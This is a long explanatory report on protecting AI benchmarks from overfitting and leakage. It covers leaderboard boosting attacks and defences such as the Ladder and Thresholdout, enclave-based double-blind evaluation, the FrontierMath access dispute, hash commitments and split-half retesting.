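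Ordinary rounding of scores does almost nothing to stop the attack. Blum and Hardt prove that their attack still works as long as the reported scores are within 1/√n of the exact ones, which is about 3 points for 1,000 items. Kaggle at the time rounded to five decimal places. Even rounding to whole percentages would not help here. An attacker who kept only the sheets that the leaderboard showed at 51% or more would reach about 67%, slightly more than with exact scores, because the sheets just above 50% contribute little to the vote.

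Rounding scores to the nearest ten points would hide nearly all the differences between random answer sheets, but it would also hide a real improvement from 66% to 74%. A developer whose model scores close to 75% could still learn from tiny changes, because the reported score switches from 70% to 80% at that point.

### Reporting only clear records

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed to resist their own attack, decides when to report a new score at all. The evaluator chooses a margin and follows these steps for each submission:

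1. Score the new model on all the items.
2. If it beats the developer's best reported score by more than the margin, report the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

With a margin of 3 points, a developer can set at most about 34 records, no matter how many models they submit. When a submission doesn't set a record, they learn only that the model was not clearly better than the best so far.

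The Ladder guarantees that the best reported score stays close to the best true score, with an error on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), even if the developer adapts to every reply. The guarantee does not cover the other models' scores. This restriction matters because, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve efficiently, no practical method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen models.

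The Ladder's guarantee is of little use on tests of realistic size. With 1,000 items, 500 submissions and a 3-point margin, the proof allows an error of about 47 points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that keeping the error to one point takes about a million items, and asks why an organiser with that many wouldn't give them to competitors as training data. It also notes that nobody had found an efficient attack that reaches the error limit in the proof, so the Ladder may protect scores better than the proof shows.

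It works well against the boosting attack. Even with a margin of zero, only about seven of 500 random sheets will set a new record. A vote among those seven would score about 55%, about the same as the best single sheet.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a more persistent attack that gets around *The Ladder*'s rule. The rule reveals the actual score whenever a model sets a clear record, so an attacker can watch for jumps in the score. The attacker tries many meaningless features, finds the one responsible for the latest jump, keeps it and looks for the next one. In a simulation with shuffled answers, which no feature could truly predict, all ten features the attacker selected matched the hidden answers by chance. A model built from them could strongly overfit to the public leaderboard.

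An attacker can also open a new account for each submission. A new account has no previous best, so the evaluator always reports its score, and the original boosting attack works again. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version of the Ladder that compares each submission with the scores already on the leaderboard instead of the same team's earlier scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* recommends combining the Ladder with daily submission limits and a ban on secret accounts.

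The larger the margin, the more an honest developer must improve a model before the reported score changes. Blum and Hardt offer a version that calculates the margin from the data, so nobody has to guess it. The margin is s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new model and the previous best, and n is the number of items. If the two models differ on 10% of 1,000 items, the margin is about one point, so a developer who gains half a point gets the same reply as one whose model has become worse.

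Much of what the Ladder withholds is noise. In the Kaggle contest that Blum and Hardt reran, only two of the other nine in the public top ten differed significantly from the leader on the private data. The automatic margin is also not very strict, since a model no better than the previous best has roughly a 15% chance of passing it.

### Comparing with a practice score

If the developer has a practice set, the evaluator can often confirm a score without revealing anything new. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* presents a method for this called Thresholdout, which works as follows:

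1. Score the model on both the practice set and the hidden test.
2. Compare the gap between the two scores with a threshold, after adding a little random noise.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, report the practice score.
4. If it is above, report the hidden score with random noise added.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a model scores 80% on the practice items and 78% on the hidden test, the reply is "80%", and the developer learns only that the practice score is close to the hidden one. If the developer then trains on the practice items until the model scores 90% on them and 79% on the hidden ones, the reply might be 78.4%. The developer can then see that the model has overfitted, but can't tell its exact hidden score.

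The boosting attack gets almost no information about the hidden items from Thresholdout. Random sheets score about 50% on both sets, so the evaluator nearly always returns the practice score, which doesn't depend on the hidden items. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for ensuring that no single record in a dataset (here, a test item) has much effect on what an outsider sees.

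In theory, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, the number of hidden items, as long as the developer overfits to the practice set no more than about n² times. The paper demonstrated it only on synthetic data, and an evaluator cannot work out from these growth rates how much noise a 1,000-item test would need. The practice set also has to be as difficult as the hidden test, which is true of AILuminate's but not always of ARC Prize's public tasks.

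An honest developer who hasn't overfitted loses little, but can't learn the hidden score more precisely than the threshold allows. This imprecision would be a serious drawback for a public ranking whose leading models are a point apart.

For certification, the evaluator can report even less. The same paper describes a method called SparseValidate, which lets the developer ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model reaches a required score. It works best when most of the answers are predictable. Suppose a developer may try up to 20 models and stops at the first pass. Every reply before that is "fail", so the developer has nothing to adapt to, and the 20 models can be treated as a list fixed in advance. On 1,000 items, an evaluator can be 95% sure that all 20 scores are within 5.8 points of their true values, compared with 4.3 points for one model.

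That advantage shrinks if each "fail" comes with a general-case report, because developers can then adapt to the report. An evaluator who wants to provide both pass/fail results and reports should base the reports on different items from the ones that decide who passes.

### Why scores in several categories reveal more

The Ladder's protection depends on records being rare. Language-model benchmarks usually report scores in several categories, so a model can set a record in many ways. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) examined how this affects that protection.

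Suppose three models take a test of maths and coding, in this order:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 50% |

On a leaderboard that shows only averages, B sets a record and C doesn't, so C's score stays hidden. But C is the best model for someone who cares only about coding. A leaderboard that serves every user has to report C as well, which reveals more about the items.

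Allouah and Duchi define frontier capacity as the largest number of models that can become best in turn, each by a fixed margin under some weighting of the categories. If users can weight the categories freely, this number can grow exponentially with the number of categories. In one simulation, 36 categories were enough for 4,096 models to take the lead one after another.

For any fixed number of categories, the number of items needed still grows only with log k, where k is the number of models, as it does for the ordinary Ladder. Once the number of categories is a large enough multiple of log k, the number of items needed grows with √k, as it would if the evaluator had promised an accurate score for every model. This is true even if the evaluator reveals only which model is best and not its score. Since log k is about 9 for 10,000 models, a benchmark with a few dozen categories could plausibly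 lose the Ladder's advantage, although the theory doesn't give a usable constant.

### False winners on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi then used a version of the boosting attack on archived results from four real benchmarks. They took two existing models that tended to fail different items and built thousands of routers, programs that send each question to one model or the other by a random rule. Some routers do well on a particular set of items by luck alone. A final router then sent each question to the model that most of these lucky routers had used.

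They ran the attack under two reporting rules. Under the single-score rule, the evaluator reported a result only when it set a new overall record. Under the multi-category rule, the evaluator reported a router's category scores unless an earlier model had done at least as well in every category and better in at least one. In each of 250 trials, they randomly split the items into a set that the attacker reused and a set held back as fresh items. A false winner is a final router that came first against the real models on the reused items but not on the fresh ones.

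| Benchmark | Categories | Reused items | False winners, category scores | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router ranked first on the fresh items in any trial. The published best scores were also wrong. Averaged across the benchmarks, the best score reported at some point in the worst tenth of trials differed from the best score on fresh items by at least 8.4 points with category scores and 4.1 points with a single score.

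The reason for the difference is clearest on HELM Lite, where a random router almost never beat the best overall score of the real models, which had already taken the test. The single-score rule therefore revealed a router's result in fewer than one trial in a hundred. The multi-category rule revealed an average of nearly 13,000 results per trial, because many routers had some combination of category scores that no earlier model matched.

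The multi-category attack could start only if the evaluator had reported the category scores of both original models. On all four benchmarks, the share of trials in which this happened equals the false-winner rate, so the attack apparently succeeded every time it could start.

These rates do not estimate how often real leaderboards rank the wrong model first. The attack took 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, and its only purpose was to exploit the leaderboard. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, it had to beat only seven real models. Allouah and Duchi say their results leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development. Developers might use category scores mainly to find real weaknesses, or their models might be too similar for luck to matter much.

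The results do weaken one reason for confidence in existing benchmarks. Kaggle's competitors saw only one score per submission, so their good record is weak evidence about developers who see ten. The failure rates in a general-case report are also category scores, so an evaluator who sends such a report after every test should count them as information the test has revealed.

### Protecting several scores at once

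Allouah and Duchi propose an extension of the Ladder, called the Frontier Ladder. The evaluator keeps a list of category scores for models that were once clearly best, and handles each new model in four steps:

1. Find the weighting of categories under which the new model has its largest lead over the list.
2. Compare that lead with a threshold, adding random noise to the comparison.
3. If the lead is large enough, add the model's category scores to the list, again with noise. Otherwise, leave the list alone.
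4. Use only the list to answer requests for the best score under any weighting.

The evaluator has to check every allowed weighting, not just the one a user has asked about. Otherwise, if the current user cared only about maths, a model that is perfect at coding and hopeless at maths would be left off the list, and the next user, asking about coding, would not see it.

The Frontier Ladder keeps the best score accurate under every allowed weighting, but it needs a very large test. Ignoring constants and logarithms, getting the error down to 5 points takes about 1,800 items with one category and about 700,000 with five. For 10,000 models, adding noise to every answer would take about 40,000 items, so with five categories the Frontier Ladder makes sense only for an enormous number of submissions. Allouah and Duchi ask whether a simpler mechanism can work at realistic test sizes.

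They also tried the margin without the noise on two of the benchmarks. On HELM Capabilities, requiring a lead of more than half a point cut the false-winner rate from 93.2% to 66.8% with category scores, and from 56.0% to 8.4% with a single score. Larger margins reduced false winners further but also hid real improvements, which past a certain point made the published scores less accurate.

A less demanding option is to restrict the comparisons. If users can rank models by any one category but can't combine categories, each category works like a separate Ladder. Ten categories with a 3-point margin then allow about 330 records in total, instead of a number that grows exponentially. Users who care about a mixture of categories would have no official ranking for it. Another option is to give developers one overall score during development and publish category scores only when a model is released.

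### Deciding when to retire items

These rules slow how quickly developers learn about the test from their scores, but none of them can restore a test once developers have learned too much. To replace such a test, the evaluator needs new items and a rule for when to introduce them.

In April, MLCommons published a plan for replacing AILuminate's prompts. It will retire prompts according to measurements of how they perform, and it lists several warning signs:

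- The prompt no longer separates safer models from less safe ones.
- Nearly every model passes.
- Results on different prompts start to move together.

Reserve prompts then replace the retired ones. After each change, MLCommons will recalculate how well the whole set covers the 12 hazards, how difficult the prompts are and how varied their language is. Any gap becomes part of the specification for the next prompts. MLCommons says it is building the first parts of this system during 2026, and its announcement gives no numerical thresholds.

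These measurements should find worn-out prompts, whether developers have memorised them or their models have become safer. They are worse at finding adaptive overfitting, which can be spread thinly across a whole test. In the boosting attack, the chance of a right answer rises from 50% to 65% on every item, so no single item looks unusual. To limit this kind of overfitting, an evaluator can also retire items after a set number of reported scores, regardless of the measurements.

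MLCommons supports its plan with AILuminate's longevity score of 75 on BenchRisk, which McGregor and colleagues developed. The private version of ARC-AGI comes second with 52, and no other benchmark exceeds 28. BenchRisk assigns a severity between 0 and 1 to each way a benchmark can fail and assumes the failure will happen unless the evaluator has taken precautions. For example, letting developers run a test an unlimited number of times has a severity of 0.8. Restricting on-demand testing cuts the likelihood of this failure by 70%, which earns the benchmark 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 points.

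Experts chose these numbers by judgement, and when five raters separately assessed one benchmark, they agreed only moderately. BenchRisk began as a list of problems that its creators found while building MLCommons' safety tests, and at least one of those creators helped to create AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this history may favour the benchmarks they assessed early. They compared longevity scores with how quickly models caught up with humans on seven benchmarks, but consider that sample far too small for conclusions.

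ARC-AGI's private set is a useful warning because it has the second-highest score despite suspected overfitting. BenchRisk's list covered unlimited testing but not a very large number of tests, so McGregor and colleagues have proposed a new entry for the latter.

### Linking old scores to new ones

New items are rarely exactly as hard as the ones they replace, especially if the evaluator retires whatever most models pass. A model that scored 80% last year and one that scores 76% on the new test may therefore be hard to compare. MLCommons plans to base its measurements on item response theory, which test designers use for exams such as the SAT. In its simplest form, the chance that a model passes an item is

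1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The evaluator can use this formula to put two sets of items on one scale, provided that some models have taken both.

Suppose a reference model scores 80% on the old items and 70% on the new ones. If all items within a set are equally difficult, θ − b is 1.39 for the old items and 0.85 for the new ones, so the new items are harder by 0.54. A later model that scores 76% on the new items has a θ − b of 1.15 there and would have 1.69 on the old items, a score of about 84%. It is therefore better than the reference model, despite its lower published score.

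This calculation gives the wrong result if the reference model had overfitted to the old items. Its drop from 80% to 70% would then reflect the loss of an inflated score, not harder questions. The evaluator would credit the later model with 84% when it deserved 76%, and the old inflation would carry over into every new score. The safest reference models are ones whose developers never received feedback from the test. The GSM1k paper took a similar approach, checking the new test's difficulty with two models trained before the original test existed.

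If the old models are no longer available, the evaluator can keep some old items in the new test and compare models on those. But developers have had the most chances to overfit to these common items. Reserve items are a better choice. The evaluator can mix them into each official test without counting them toward the score, so it already knows how current models do on them by the time they count. This does expose the items to any developer who runs the model on its own servers.

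### Drawing different items each time

An evaluator with a large pool can also draw a new random selection for every test. In the model by Truong and colleagues described earlier, this makes the developer prepare more broadly, but the benefit wears off as the developer sees more draws.

Smaller draws reveal less but give noisier scores. If the score on a single task has variance σ², the average over k tasks has variance about σ²/k. Drawing new items each time also makes it harder to see progress. For two versions whose results differ on 10% of items, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point if both are tested on the same 1,000 items, and about 2 points if each is tested on a separate draw of 1,000.

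Truong and colleagues find that an evaluator can keep its advantage by correcting the pool, which means finding kinds of task that it neglects and adding them. If F is the total number of relevant tasks and the evaluator corrects a share ρ of its selection in each round, their rule of thumb for the best size of draw is

k* = σρF / (√(ρF) − σ)

With 900 tasks, a correction rate of 10% and σ = 0.46, which fits single questions with a 70% pass rate, the formula gives about five tasks per round. A score based on five questions has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, which is too large to compare models. The number is so small because the formula adds the variance of the score to the harm from specialisation, giving a unit of each equal weight. It makes more sense if each "task" is a whole dataset, which the model also allows. The more useful result is that an evaluator who corrects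 the pool faster can show more tasks in each round.

They tested this in a simulation with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro and an evaluator who at first knew of only half of the eight skills involved. Without corrections, the loss from specialisation kept growing over 200 rounds, and grew faster with larger draws. With a correction rate of 10% or 20%, the loss rose at first and then declined. The losses were small, at most about 0.006 on a measure of usefulness that ranged from roughly 0.25 to 0.55 across the simulated models. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its importance.

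The worst results came from large draws and slow corrections. Truong and colleagues point out that many benchmarks have both by default, since they publish every task and rarely update them. They doubt that a shortage of new tasks is the main reason. Researchers publish hundreds of benchmarks a year, but HELM, a widely used collection, added only about 20 in five years because each one takes so much work to prepare.

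## Keeping items secret while letting others check the test

New items stay useful only while developers haven't seen them, and running the test can be enough to expose them. Most evaluators reach a commercial model through its developer's API, the interface other software uses to send requests to the model. A single run of the test therefore sends every item to the developer's servers as readable text.

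Whether the items stay secret then depends on what the developer logs. Companies routinely record requests for purposes such as tracing faults and catching abuse. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, compares this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Students remember few of the questions, so each sitting leaks little, whereas a server can store the whole test word for word. The developer may later train on the log without noticing that it contains the test. The log lacks the answer key, but Wang and Heckel's experiments suggest that questions alone can be useful training material.

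It is hard to know how often private test items leak through API logs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites no documented case, though outsiders could rarely detect one. The paper does cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues as strong evidence that benchmark items had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. That study looked at maths tests that anyone could download, so it is weak evidence about private items sent through an API.

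### Contracts and the evaluator's own machines

The usual safeguard is a contract in which the developer promises not to keep the items, like the one ARC Prize requires for its semi-private tasks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, reports that such contracts and "zero-logging" rules have long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential. A contract costs little and works with any model. But the evaluator can't see whether the developer keeps its promise, and an honest developer can break it by accident, for example when an engineer turns on detailed logging to trace a fault.

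Scale AI, which sells training data and runs private leaderboards called SEAL, relies less on promises. According to Truong and colleagues, it blocks models that may have seen its prompts through an API. If an evaluator applied that rule strictly, every developer would need new items for each new model.

An evaluator that can run the model on its own machines avoids the problem. This is easy when the developer has published the model's weights. It also works in face recognition, where companies submit their algorithms to NIST and never see the test pictures. NIST's new programme for AI models does the same, starting with image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. The developers of leading commercial models rarely agree to this, because anyone who copies the weights has the product. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted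 weights to keep a benchmark secret.

Tlaie and Farrell (*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, 2025) would prefer evaluators to work at the developer's premises but think this isn't feasible for now. They recommend combining legal agreements and physical controls with secure hardware. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods leave evaluators' secrets especially exposed. The table compares the main options.

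| Safeguard | Who can read the items | Who can copy the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-retention contract | Evaluator and developer | Developer | The evaluator can't check that the developer complies |
| Evaluator's own machines | Evaluator | Evaluator and developer | Developers of commercial models rarely agree |
| Secure hardware | Evaluator, if the system works as claimed | Developer, on the same condition | Both sides must trust the hardware and review each other's code |

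### How secure hardware hides both sides' secrets

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's operator can't look into. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a second, temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a technician who opened the machine and copied that memory would get only scrambled data.

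Encryption doesn't help if the program inside the enclave sends the data somewhere else. So before uploading any secrets, each side needs to know what software is running. As each layer of software loads, the computer calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The chip signs the hashes, and each side compares them with the ones it expects. This check is called attestation. Each side also includes a fresh random number in its request so that nobody can reuse an old reply.

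A matching hash proves only that the enclave is running a particular file. To know what that file does, someone has to rebuild the software from its public source code and get an identical file.

So far, this protects one customer from a cloud company, but a benchmark test involves two parties that want to hide things from each other, including code. Google doesn't want to reveal everything that makes Gemini run, and an evaluator may want to hide how it grades. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions on an approved list. The list can include adding two arrays of numbers, but not sending data over a network. The evaluator can then be confident that the hidden code has no direct way to send the prompts out, even without seeing how that code works.

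### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced that they had tested a commercial model this way. Each held a different part of the test:

- Google DeepMind held the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast commercial model. Google Cloud provided the enclave.
- MLCommons provided AILuminate prompts from its reserve, which no model had ever processed. They covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime.
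- AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, encrypted those prompts and decrypted the responses, which its staff then graded.
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.
- OpenMined, another non-profit, provided PySyft, the software that handles uploads and approvals.

The technical report by Trask and colleagues sets out a run in seven steps:

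1. The developer prepares the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the prompts and its own code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. The only extra power this gives is the ability to switch it off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for the signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model or the prompts to develop against.
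5. Each side uploads its secrets and its code, with the hidden parts blacked out.
6. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should get it.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google couldn't see the prompts or responses, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. Google therefore couldn't tell which prompts Gemini had failed unless an evaluator told it. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest that draws on AVERI's account, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The partners published no safety score, so the pilot gives outsiders evidence only about the method.

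This trial was much more demanding than the one in 2024, when the UK's AI institute and Anthropic tested an earlier version of the system with GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. Neither side risked exposing anything confidential in that earlier test.

Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took far more effort than the computing. They put the loss of speed below 5%, but that figure comes from earlier measurements by the chip manufacturer. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that inference on its newer chips runs at up to 98% of normal speed, again by the company's own measurements. Model size is a harder problem than speed. The pilot ran on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 such processors, with encrypted connections between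 them.

### How much the pilot still relied on Google

The pilot fell short of its design in three ways that matter to an evaluator who distrusts Google. First, Gemini's software includes proprietary functions that Google couldn't replace with open-source ones without a lot of engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted that it therefore couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that the code used only approved functions. Second, outsiders can't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because each build includes a private signing key, although Google publishes the expected hashes and has had the build process externally validated. Third, Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

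The usual case for enclaves assumes that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer won't collude against a customer. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's developer. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, according to MINT Research, and a future test of Gemini could also use an outside provider. Google would then have to trust the enclave to protect its weights on a competitor's machines, just as AVERI had to trust the enclave to protect its prompts on Google's machines.

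Even so, the arrangement probably works well against accidental logging, which is the evaluator's concern when the company is honest, but it offers less protection against a developer that controls the machines and is determined to cheat.

### Problems that an enclave doesn't solve

An enclave protects items only from the moment they enter it. If an evaluator has already sent a prompt through an API, running it in an enclave later won't make it secret again. MLCommons's reserve of unused prompts mattered for this reason.

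Attestation covers the software that starts up in the enclave, but not the model's weights, which the developer loads afterwards. A dishonest developer could therefore load a more cautious version of the model than the one it sells. The evaluator could look for this by sending the same harmless questions to the enclave and the public service and comparing the answers. Publishing a hash of the tested weights and having the public service prove that it uses the same ones would be a stronger check. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that already does something similar. It runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, its software and its system prompt are approved.

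Repeated scores still leak information about the items. If the result goes back to the developer, hidden code could also encode parts of the prompts in it, for instance in the last decimal places of a long list of numbers. A single letter grade can carry almost no hidden information.

An enclave also can't fix flaws in the test itself, such as the limitations of AILuminate that MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists. The test covers only the hazards in its standard, uses single artificial prompts instead of long conversations, and relies on a grader that makes mistakes. A good grade means only that a model seems no riskier than a reference group of available models, not that it is safe.

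### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

All these safeguards depend on the evaluator wanting to keep its items from the developer. Epoch AI, however, had agreed to share most of the original FrontierMath problems with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions and owns them. OpenAI has access to the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50.

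Few people knew this in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before the announcement. Most of the mathematicians who wrote them reportedly believed that only Epoch would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, especially with the mathematicians.

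OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter urged Epoch to get this in writing. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, on the same forum, includes a more serious objection. A company could keep such a promise and still cause adaptive overfitting by using the problems to check which training methods work best. People at OpenAI denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 in any way, but outsiders could not check this.

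The holdout set was supposed to provide one. An Epoch representative described it in the LessWrong discussion as "separate, unseen". But Epoch was still preparing the set in January 2025, so it wasn't available to confirm o3's score when OpenAI announced it. Readers of Epoch's full statement understood it to mean that OpenAI would receive the holdout questions without the solutions, which would make "unseen" too strong a description.

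Fifty questions can also reveal only a large effect. Suppose a model scores about 25%, and the holdout questions are as hard as the other 250. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is then

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 250) ≈ 6.7 points

so the gap would have to reach about 13 points to stand out clearly from chance. A model could owe a third of its score to overfitting and still pass this check.

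Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* now discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Readers who want to allow for this can't tell how many points, if any, to subtract from OpenAI's scores. Comparing developers is harder still because any benefit from exclusive access goes to only one of them. Rankings that include OpenAI's models would be fairest if they used only problems that no developer has seen.

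A conflict of interest can arise even if no one shares a test item. Truong and colleagues point out that Scale AI's clients may have an advantage on its leaderboards if the training data they buy resembles the test. AVERI tries to avoid financial ties. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment for the pilot and accepts no cash from frontier AI companies, although it does accept free API use from several, including Google DeepMind. AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, has suggested that the industry could fund audits jointly, or that developers could pay for an auditor but not choose it. From 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits.

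### Publishing the design and hiding the content

People who can't see the items can't reproduce a score, but they can still judge how the evaluator produced it. Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content (the items, answers and scoring rules) private and making its design (what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so) public. For a test on drug interactions, an evaluator might publish the share of questions on each kind of drug, how pharmacists wrote and checked the questions, and whether models with higher scores make fewer mistakes in real pharmacies.

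The SAT is their main precedent. The College Board, which runs it, keeps questions still in use secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Outside specialists also monitor how individual questions perform. NIST takes the same approach to testing face recognition. It runs every company's software on the same hidden pictures, often keeps the pictures secret afterwards, and publishes detailed error rates, including differences between demographic groups.

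Both precedents are hard to copy. NIST is a government institute with no product to sell, and a new evaluator won't gain its reputation by adopting its secrecy. The College Board can follow students for years to validate the SAT because the test changes little, whereas a developer may replace a model before anyone has studied how it performs in use. Truong and colleagues base their proposal on five case studies and economic theory, so there is no direct evidence yet of how much public design increases trust in a secret AI benchmark.

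Their proposal also keeps the pass marks private, along with the formula that combines results into a score. They argue that Chatbot Arena's public rating formula gives developers a target. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), which they cite, supports hiding the formula in some cases. People who don't know how much each part of their performance will count have to spread their effort. This can work better than any open scheme when they dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the evaluator does. But an evaluator with a secret formula could wait for the results and then choose weights that favour a funder.

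### Committing to the items in advance

An evaluator can rule that out by publishing a hash of the formula, and of the items, before testing begins. The procedure takes three steps:

1. Put the items, answers and scoring rules in a file, together with a long random number.
2. Calculate the file's hash and publish it with the date.
3. When the items retire, publish the file, so that anyone can recalculate the hash and see that it matches.

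Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so a match shows that the evaluator has not changed the file since the first date. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the contents. Without it, a laptop could try all of the roughly one million possible answer keys for ten four-option questions in seconds.

Publishing a hash of the test takes almost no effort, but it proves little on its own. The items may still be wrong, and the evaluator may have shown them to a favoured developer. Epoch could have published a hash of FrontierMath on the first day and still given OpenAI the problems. A dishonest evaluator could also publish hashes of several different tests and later reveal only the one that suits it. To prevent this, the evaluator should give the test's hash with every published score. It should also list everyone outside its staff who has seen the items.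 Readers of FrontierMath scores lacked this information.

Releasing items after they are retired lets outsiders check old scores and rerun the test on any model that is still available. But outsiders have to wait a long time for most of the items. If an evaluator retires a fifth of its items each year, 80% of the items behind today's score will still be secret a year from now. The first items released may also be unrepresentative, because evaluators tend to retire items that no longer distinguish between models. Choosing some of the items to retire at random would give outsiders a fairer sample.

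Some test items can never be published. Several of AVERI's prompts concerned chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. HELM withholds some medical items to protect patients, though it publishes nearly everything else.

### Independent review and appeals

Reviewers can detect a widespread problem by confidentially inspecting a small random sample of live items. If 42% of a test's items have errors, as Epoch eventually found in FrontierMath, a random sample of ten has a 99.6% chance of including at least one faulty item. If only 2% have errors, the reviewer needs about 100 items for an 87% chance. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error, and checking one research-level maths problem could take an expert days. Each reviewer could also leak the items, so it makes sense to use few reviewers and to exclude anyone who works for a developer.

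Developers also need a way to object. A developer can't argue that a question it has never seen was ambiguous, but it may still have good grounds for suspicion, for example if its model does well on privacy in AILuminate's practice test and badly in the official one. It could then appeal the grade for that category. An independent panel would regrade a random sample of the model's official responses without knowing the original verdicts. If the panel disagreed with the grader too often, the evaluator would correct the fault and rescore every model, since the same fault may have affected competitors.

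The panel has to check passes as well as failures. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 items correctly, but the grader fails 20 of the correct answers and passes 20 of the wrong ones. These errors cancel out, leaving the correct score of 90%. If the panel fixes only the wrongful failures, the appeal raises the score to 92%, two points too high.

If a dispute comes down to one item, the evaluator can show that item to the developer and then retire it. If the evaluator published a separate hash for each item, each computed with its own random number, it can also prove that this item was in the original test without revealing any others. But the evaluator has to limit such appeals, or they will amount to item-by-item feedback.

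## Testing whether a higher score is a real improvement

The retest may overstate the model's ability even if a panel confirms that the grader judged every response correctly. After giving feedback, the evaluator needs to know how much of the next score increase would carry over to items the developer has never seen. The most reliable way to find out is to set some items aside before giving any feedback.

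### Splitting the items in advance

The procedure takes five steps:

1. Test the model on all the items.
2. Group the items by category and by whether the model passed, then split each group at random into a disclosed half and a reserved half.
3. Give the developer feedback on the disclosed half only.
4. After the developer has changed the model, test it again on every item in both halves.
5. Compare the change in score on the reserved half with the change on the disclosed half.

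Grouping the items first gives both halves nearly the same starting score. All variants of one original should go into the same half, for the reason given earlier for practice sets.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, split evenly into a disclosed half and a reserved half, and the model passes 60% of each. The evaluator sends the developer the 200 items that the model failed in the disclosed half, with their answers. On the retest, the model scores 85% on the disclosed half and 68% on the reserved half.

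The developer knew nothing about the reserved items, so the best estimate of the real gain is 8 points. The score gap is 17 points, and its standard error is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 500 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 500) ≈ 2.6 points

The gap is more than six standard errors, so chance can't plausibly explain it. Someone who saw only the total score would think the model had improved from 60% to 76.5%, which is about twice the real gain.

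The 8-point gain is also uncertain. Suppose that, of the 500 reserved items, the changed model passes 14% that it used to fail and fails 6% that it used to pass. The standard error of the gain is then √((0.20 − 0.08²) / 500), or about 2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 12 points.

The evaluator should report the change on each half as well as the gap between them, because a gap can also come from a falling score on the reserved half. When Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned models on 100 leaked arithmetic items, accuracy on 100 untouched items fell by 9 points in one model and by 34 in another. Much of the second model's gap arose because its accuracy declined generally, while training on the leaked items kept accuracy on those items from falling too.

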